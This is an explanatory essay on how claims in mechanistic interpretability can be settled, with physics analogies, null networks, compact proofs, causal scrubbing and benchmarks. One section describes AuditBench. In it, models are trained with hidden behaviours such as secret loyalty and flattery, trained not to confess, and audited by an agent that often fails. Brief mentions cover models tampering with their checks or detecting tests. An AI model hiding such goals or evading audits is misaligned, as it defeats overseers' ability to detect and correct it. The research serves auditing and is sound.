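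Both groups had sound experiments on the same kind of network, which is possible because much of the evidence fits either account. The five values in the example add up to zero, and it follows that the number a neuron assigns to a shuffle is a weighted sum of entries in the standard representation's matrix. A network full of position checks will therefore use the same 17 directions as one that looks up matrices. Stander and colleagues argued that most of Chughtai's evidence is of this kind, and reported that they could find no sign of the network multiplying matrices, apart from the trivial one-entry case. Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the combined matrix almost exactly from the neurons, but being able to calculate it from them doesn't show that the network arrived at it by multiplying. (Relations seem to have been good. Stander and colleagues thank Nanda, a co-author of the rival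 account, for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.)

### Proofs as a test of explanations

By this point the groups had different explanations, each of which passed its own tests. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggested a common test, which is how well an explanation helps prove that the network is accurate. They write a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The program must never overstate the accuracy, even if the explanation is false. A program that always returned zero would meet this requirement but be useless, and one that ran the network on every input would find the exact accuracy without any explanation. An explanation does well on this test if it lets the program guarantee a high accuracy with much less calculation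 than running every input.

The guarantee has to allow for the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, and the program calculates it using the most harmful effect those parts could have. The investigator therefore doesn't have to choose what to substitute for the missing parts, a choice that changes a faithfulness score.

The toy problem was to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Gross and colleagues had worked out that their one-head transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Testing all 16.8 million inputs took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92 percent across 151 networks. A proof that used part of the explanation needed about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent. A proof that used more of the explanation needed about 2 million and guaranteed at least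 70 percent. Some of the proofs that needed the least computation guaranteed almost nothing.

A low guarantee is hard to interpret, because a correct explanation can produce one. Gross and colleagues found that small leftover errors in several parts of a network largely cancel in practice, but add up to a very large total if the proof must assume they combine in the worst way. The test is therefore better at confirming explanations than at refuting them.

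Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; not the team that answered Makelov and colleagues about patching) used it on the dispute about shuffles in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They first found a regularity that both sides had missed. The matrices of the standard representation rearrange five evenly spaced vectors, as shuffles rearrange cards. Each neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors, and all 25 pairs use the same list of five values. So the matrices are present, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, but they act by permuting a small set of vectors, which is why Stander and colleagues saw cosets.

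If this is right, the score for an answer depends only on how it differs from the right answer, which makes a short proof possible. The clock has the same property, so the example modulo 7 shows how the argument works. One calculation establishes that the right answer scores at least 1.60 higher than any other for all 49 input pairs. If every score from the real network is within 0.79 of the formula's, the network must be right on all 49.

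In the same example, a proof can separate accounts that testing can't. For 3 + 5, a pizza network gives the right answer a score of 0.85, while the clock formula gives it 2.00. The network still answers correctly, but a proof that starts from this clock formula can allow a difference of at most 0.79. The actual difference is 1.15, so the proof cannot certify the answer.

For the shuffles, the proofs by Wu and colleagues ran three times faster than testing every pair, and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. When they tried to build proofs from the two earlier explanations alone, they got no useful guarantee that was also faster than testing every pair. This is good evidence that their account is more complete, though they translated their rivals' explanations into proofs themselves, and someone more committed to those explanations might have found a better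 translation. For the 55 percent of networks without a strong guarantee, the explanation may be wrong, or the leftover errors may be too large for the method.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing any account of a mechanism, however investigators arrived at it. But a proof certifies the network's accuracy, and two different explanations could support equally good proofs of the same accuracy. Here, testing all the pairs had already established the accuracy, so only the quality of the explanation was in question.

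### One template for several circuits

Since 2025 researchers have also tried to show that the rival accounts describe the same algorithm at different levels of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 11 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5. A network that added modulo 15 could work out the sum's remainders for 3 and 5 separately and combine them.

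A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use, so addition modulo a prime has no useful exact cosets. The paper uses approximate ones instead. A neuron tuned to one frequency is positive for some of the numbers and negative for others. The positive ones form an approximate coset, which narrows down the answer, and several frequencies together leave one candidate. The number of frequencies the network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. On this view, the clock and the pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm. The paper reports that this algorithm fits every architecture tested.

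*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) give a different sort of proof from Gross's. They construct idealised ReLU networks out of waves with random starting points, and prove that these networks almost certainly add correctly once they are wide enough. This shows that neurons that can't multiply exactly can still add by rotation, which had been in doubt since 2023. It doesn't establish that a trained network has this structure. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) claims in its title to close that gap for groups in general, and its analysis uses the same representations as Chughtai and colleagues.

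The shared template is an advance, particularly because it brings cosets back into the explanation of modular addition, where exact cosets were no help. But a description loose enough to cover both the clock and the pizza can't predict how they will differ. Someone who wants to know which sums a network will get wrong after losing all but one of its circles still has to find out which of the two it uses. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), which compares four architectures modulo 59, describes ordinary attention as "claimed to learn" clocks and fixed attention as claimed to learn pizzas, and treats both names as labels for interpretations.

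## Criteria that would let a claim about a network's mechanism count as settled

The researchers who disagreed about modular addition and card shuffles had already tested their networks on every possible input, so more such tests could not have settled the disagreement. The physics episodes suggest other criteria.

| What helped the physicists | Counterpart for a claim about a network |
|---|---|
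| A measured size for the main background, such as the neutrons in Gargamelle | A measured size for every other way of getting the same reading |
| Predictions on paper before the test, as for the protons that CERN sent into the chamber | A predicted size for an intervention that nobody has run yet, with a range outside which the claim fails |
| A method with different weaknesses, such as Stewart's demagnetised wires | A second method whose error rate investigators have measured on networks with a known mechanism |
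| A result that the experimenter did not want, such as Beck's 1.8 | A result from a team that does not know what the first team claims |
| Attention to scope, which was missing when physicists stretched the kaon limits to cover all neutral currents | A statement of which model, which inputs and what level of description the claim covers |

Researchers have already built tools that do part of this work.

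### Networks that have learned nothing

A physicist can measure a Geiger counter's background by removing the rock and taking another reading. Similarly, an investigator can measure the background of a method for analyzing neural networks by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers and repeating the analysis. This null network has no learned mechanism, so any result the method gives for it is background.

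*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, another example of the look-elsewhere effect.

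The 2025 paper ran a similar test on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property off a network's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did far better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but they did about as well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the real BERT was significantly better. Many people would take the first result alone as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can presumably learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative.

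The test itself is simple. If *n* of *B* null networks score at least as well as the real one, the probability of such a score by chance is

*p* = (1 + *n*)/(*B* + 1).

If 3 of 100 null networks match the real one, *p* is 4/101, or 0.04. Twenty null networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible *p* is then 1/21.

The investigator also has to decide what to randomise. The paper's last experiment trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from a small model, Pythia-160m. It kept the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words before any layer has processed them, and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, while the trained layers stayed somewhat higher, and by the end the difference was about 25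 standard deviations. So the trained layers add something about geography, but much of what the probe reads was already in the embeddings, and anyone who compared the probe only with guessing would have attributed all of it to the layers.

Null networks have caused the most trouble for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a very long list. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, represents something a person would recognise, such as legal language. To check this for thousands of features, they have a language model describe the text that activates each one, then test whether the description predicts where else that feature is active.

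Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on versions of them with random weights. In the largest, with 6.9 billion weights, automated descriptions of the autoencoders' features worked about equally well for the trained and random versions. At the smallest sizes, they worked better for the trained models. In a control where each word got new random numbers every time it appeared, the descriptions worked hardly better than chance.

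The descriptions of features in the random networks were probably accurate. If a word keeps a consistent embedding, a random network produces a distinctive signal whenever the word appears, and an autoencoder can find it. "Active on this word" is then a correct description of a feature the network never learned. When Heap and colleagues measured how many different words each feature responded to, features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few at every layer, while those in the trained networks responded to more words in later layers. They say that autoencoders may well capture something learned, but that the score for the descriptions can't show it.

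*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and left the model itself unchanged. One version fixed its list of directions at random values. Another fixed a random rule for which text activates each feature. The third let each direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point.

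| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single features that match a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version did especially well on the first two tests, but it is not a pure null because its directions could change during training. Each had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where identical directions score 1. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction could meet that limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it had learned, while two random directions in that space typically score about 0.02. The versions with only random directions or random activation rules are better evidence that these tests are too easy.

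### Networks with a known answer

An investigator can use null networks to measure how often a method finds something that isn't there. To measure how often it misses something real, she needs a network, or at least some data, whose structure she knows in advance.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test of this kind. They created artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space, then trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models, all four types reconstructed about 71 percent of the variation. Three of them had found only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth had found 43 percent. When all the directions were equally common, the fourth type found 99.9 percent of them, while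 another type found 3 of the 3,200 even though it reconstructed 67 percent of the variation. With real activations, the true directions are unknown, so an investigator would have seen only the percentages of variation.

The usual tool for mechanisms is *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into transformer weights. The paper suggests using the resulting networks to calibrate interpretability methods, and says that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way.

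Compiled weights also look little like trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore provides 86 small transformers trained to carry out compiled programs, so that the weights are more natural but the circuits are still known. On these networks, ACDC, which finds circuits by trying to cut connections one at a time, recovered the true circuit much better than subnetwork probing, an older method. ACDC's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of EAP-IG, the gradient-based program whose results can vary from run to run in GPT-2.

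Each of the 86 networks does only one job, whereas a language model does many at once. The paper treats the networks as a minimum standard, since a method that can't find the circuit in them is unlikely to find one in a large model. That seems right, but a method that scores well on them could still fail on a large model. CERN's test with protons raised a similar doubt.

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, moved closer to real models with a benchmark of four tasks and five models. One half tests whether a method can find the parts of a model that matter most for a task, and the other tests whether it can find where the model keeps a particular quantity, such as the position of a name. The circuits in real models are mostly unknown, so the first half needs a score that doesn't depend on knowing them. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report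 on a competition that used the benchmark, the score combines measurements of faithfulness at many circuit sizes. This avoids judging a method only at a size that favors it, but a method can still win by finding a faithful circuit that isn't the one the network uses.

In the other half, the best method was distributed alignment search, the computer search for directions that Makelov and his critics argued about. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons. Geiger, one of the benchmark's leaders, had helped to develop the winning method. There is no sign that this affected the result, and anyone can enter a rival method, but an independent team would help guard against such influence.

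### Auditors who don't know what to look for

A known-answer network can also test the investigators if someone else plants the answer, as the Big Dog, a planted signal, tested LIGO's analysts. For language models, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to identify it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models for 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to regulating AI. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. The second method follows 2025 work by Samuel Marks, also an author of the benchmark, and others. The team then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, giving 14 × 2 × 2 models. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, that was told a behaviour was there but not which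 one. In each attempt, it could talk to the model and use one extra tool, and then it submitted ten guesses. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool.

| Tools available to the agent | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A second model that writes many varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

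The tools that read or change a model's internals helped with some models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, averaged over all five tools. Sparse autoencoders added little anywhere. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could turn up relevant evidence and still not help, because the agent rarely used the tool or could not separate the evidence from noise.

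The best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents, but much less often on models that had learned it from conversations. So a success rate on one set of planted behaviours is a poor guide to success on behaviours that arise by accident.

The benchmark also has no null cases, since every model has something to find. The agent must make ten guesses regardless of what it sees, so even a successful attempt consists mostly of wrong guesses or repeats. In real use, an auditor would need to report when there is nothing to find, and someone would have to measure how often such reports are correct. Adding a few unmodified models to the 56 would be an easy improvement.

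### Causal scrubbing

In 2022 Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* described a much stricter test than faithfulness. The investigator writes the claim as a diagram showing which part of the network computes which quantity, and from what. A program then simultaneously replaces all the values that the claim treats as interchangeable and measures how much worse the network performs.

Suppose a network reads three numbers and should answer yes if the first or the second is above 3. The claim is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two checks, and part C does nothing useful. While the network processes (5, 1, 9), the program gives A its value from (8, 0, 4), where the first number is also above 3. It gives B its value from (2, 3, 6), where the second number is also not above 3, and C its value from any input. If the claim is right, the network still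 answers yes. If D also relied on information in A about the second number, the swap would give D information about 0 instead of 1, and over many such swaps the network would make mistakes.

The method partly meets the demand for predictions in advance. Once the claim is written down, the program determines the interventions, so the investigator can't choose ones that favor the claim. The method also gives the whole claim one score, where 100 percent is the network's normal loss and 0 percent is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled.

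Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried it on its own explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. In this explanation, three heads pass the important information to the output. One further claim describes what two of these heads depend on, and a second describes what the third depends on. Adding the first claim alone gave a score of 88 percent, adding the second alone gave 84, and adding both gave 72. The score normally falls as a claim gets more specific, because there is more to swap and more to get wrong.

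They also tested the usual account of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when "A" comes up again. In a two-layer model, this account scored 35 percent. When they let the heads compare three words instead of one and let more information through some other routes, the score rose to 86 percent.

That improvement is hard to judge because each revision made the account more accurate, more permissive, or both. A claim that everything in the network matters would score 100 percent, since the program would have nothing to swap. Anyone who revises a claim until the score looks good is also in Einstein and de Haas's position, unless she tests the final version on text she has not used. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method can't determine which of them a component detects. If a claim leaves out a part that works against the answer,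 as the negative name movers do, the score can come out too high.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the main contribution had been negative. The method had shown that induction heads were less simple than people said and had given "mediocre results" for the indirect-object circuit, and within months the team had given up interpretability research. Other researchers rarely adopted the method. He thought one reason was that it makes explanations look bad, and in his opinion they are bad. A researcher who replied to him had tested the explanation of modular addition with the method, and the explanation held up quite well.

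### One invented claim, background by background

To illustrate the criteria with an invented example, suppose a group studies a language model with 144 attention heads and claims that head 8.5 passes on whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. After "The keys near the door", the model prefers "are" to "is" by a logit difference of 3.0. When the group patches in the head's output from "The key near the door", the difference drops to 0.6. This fall of 2.4, or 80 percent of the original difference, is the largest for any head. Many groups might publish at this point.

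Instead, this group lists the other things that could have produced the fall and measures each of them.

| Other explanation | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The head came out on top of 144 partly by luck | Repeat the patch on 500 new sentences | The fall is 2.2 |
| The method finds such a head in any network | Run the same search on 100 copies of the model with random weights | The largest fall in any copy is 0.4 |
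| Any disturbance here does damage | Add random changes of the same size | The fall averages 0.1 |
| The head passes on other facts about the noun | Patch between different nouns that are both singular or both plural | The fall is 0.3 |
| Later heads partly repair the damage, which hides some of the effect | Hold the later heads at their original values | The fall rises from 2.2 to 2.6 |
| The head passes on the final "s", not the number | Use plurals such as "children" and "mice" | The fall is only 0.6 |

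The 0.3 already includes the general damage, because swapping nouns also disturbs the head. Subtracting it from 2.2 leaves 1.9. The background would have to be about seven times larger to explain the whole effect, so the group can be confident that the head does something here.

It was wrong about what the head does. With "children" and "mice" the same subtraction leaves 0.3, about a sixth of 1.9. The head seems to pass on mainly that the noun ends in "s". Before running anything else, the group writes down what this new claim implies. If it patches the head's output from "The bus near the door" into "The car near the door", the model's preference should shift towards "are" by between 1.4 and 2.4, although both nouns are singular. If the head carried number after all, the shift should be about 0.3. The group runs the test and gets 1.7. (Other heads presumably stop the model from writing "the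 bus are".)

A second method would help if it were different enough from patching. The group tries a program that scores heads by their gradients, and it also ranks head 8.5 first. This adds less support than it seems to, because gradient scores estimate what patching would do, so both methods will tend to be wrong in the same cases. It would be more useful to give another team the model and the sentences, without mentioning head 8.5 or the letter "s", and ask which heads matter and what they carry.

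If that team gives the same answer, the group can stop. It has then settled that in this model, in sentences of this form, head 8.5 passes on whether the subject ends in "s", and that this accounts for about 1.9 of the 3.0. It still doesn't know how the model handles "children". Its paper would be smaller than planned, and a background the group didn't think of could still overturn the claim.

### Where the comparison with physics breaks down

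Neural network researchers have some advantages over physicists. They can repeat a run exactly, change any internal number, and build a version of the network without the effect. They also rely less on values measured elsewhere, since they can measure nearly every background in the network itself.

A researcher has to measure how much a random change to a head alters a model's output, because she has no theory from which to calculate it, as the physicists at CERN did for their neutron cascades. She also can't assume that the next network will be like this one. Networks that differ only in their random starting points can use different representations for the same task, whereas every muon has the same mass. This matters less for a popular model, since everybody who downloads GPT-2 small gets the same weights, but a company that trains a successor has to repeat the measurements.

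The more serious difficulty is that several explanations may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right without the rest of the network. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logical steps such as AND and OR, consistently from input to output, in about 536 ways on average, or more than 45,000 in all. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where patching had exactly the effects that the algorithm predicts. They found 159 such places, and each algorithm matched some of them.

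A smaller example, a network with four neurons, shows how this can happen. Neuron *p* is 1 when only the first input is on, *q* is 1 when only the second is, *r* counts how many inputs are on, and *s* is 1 when both are. The output is (*p* + *q*)/2 + (*r* − 2*s*)/2, and a value above 0.25 counts as yes.

| Inputs | *p* | *q* | *r* | *s* | Output with *p* and *q* only | Output with *r* and *s* only | Full output |
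|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One investigator reports that the network checks for "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first". Another reports that it checks for "at least one, but not both". Each has found a two-neuron circuit that gives the correct output for all four inputs and fails if either neuron is removed. The circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help choose between them.

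Setting *p* to 0 in the full network on the input (1, 0) settles the question. If only *p* and *q* mattered, the output would fall to 0, and if only *r* and *s* mattered, it would stay at 1. It falls to 0.5, so each investigator had found one of two routes by which the network computes the same result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a similar case and draws the same lesson, that when a network has several sufficient routes, the remedy is to run more tests on it.

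It is unclear whether more questions would be enough to decide among the 45,000 readings. Some of them differ only in which neurons carry out a step, and that may not matter to someone who wants to know the algorithm. But when Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer readings, which gives some hope for language models, since they learn many functions, but the effect levelled off at about four. Nobody can count the readings of a large model, so it is hard to say whether its size or the number of functions it learns would have the larger effect.

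Méloux and colleagues are open to the view that an explanation may not need to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, that describe the world in different terms but predict the same results, and they use whichever is convenient. That comparison works only for explanations that agree about everything anyone could test, and the two investigators above disagreed about what would happen if *p* were 0. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal theory of when an algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network. Someone who believes that a network has one true algorithm can use such a theory to define that claim, but still needs evidence that rules out the other algorithms.

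### Full explanation or a useful result

Some researchers have concluded that they should aim for practical usefulness instead. In his review of causal scrubbing, Shlegeris wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy, and that he did not expect anyone to. He thinks people who work with a model's internals should judge their methods by how well they do on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to check it.

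Late in 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its interpretability team had moved the same way, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problem it wants to solve. It still allows research out of curiosity, but recommends a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check that the finding is real. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), cites Anthropic's work on whether its Claude Sonnet model can tell when it is being tested, where pushing the model's activations in one direction worked better than more complex methods.

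On this view, a claim is settled when it lets researchers control the network. This gives them a stopping criterion they can meet, and it fits how people treat many things they don't fully understand. It also makes Méloux's 45,000 readings much less worrying, because any reading that gives researchers that control is good enough.

One objection is that usefulness is hard to see in advance. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had their theories, how those theories would change the world. This is a fair point about funding research, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to believe a result. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the pragmatic approach "quietly broken" because it judges interpretability by whether some chosen number goes up.

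A method can score well on a useful task for the wrong reason. In the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, partly random autoencoders were as good at making targeted edits as fully trained ones, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. Someone who had tried only the trained version might have concluded that its features were real because they were useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which is sympathetic to pragmatism, warns that a test of usefulness without a null can still produce spurious findings. DeepMind's advice to start with the simplest method would probably have caught this error, since using random directions is about as simple as a method can be. The random directions would then serve the same purpose as a null network.

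Usefulness also can't settle every kind of claim. A successful edit shows that the model contains something for it to act on, but people who worry about AI safety often want to know that something is absent, such as a hidden loyalty or a second route to some dangerous behaviour. A tool that finds things only some of the time provides little evidence of absence. The best tool in AuditBench missed the planted behaviour in 42 percent of attempts. Suppose someone thought a model was equally likely to have or not have such a behaviour, and then one attempt with that tool found nothing. They should still put the chance that the model has it at about 30 percent (0.42/1.42), even if the auditor never raised a false alarm.
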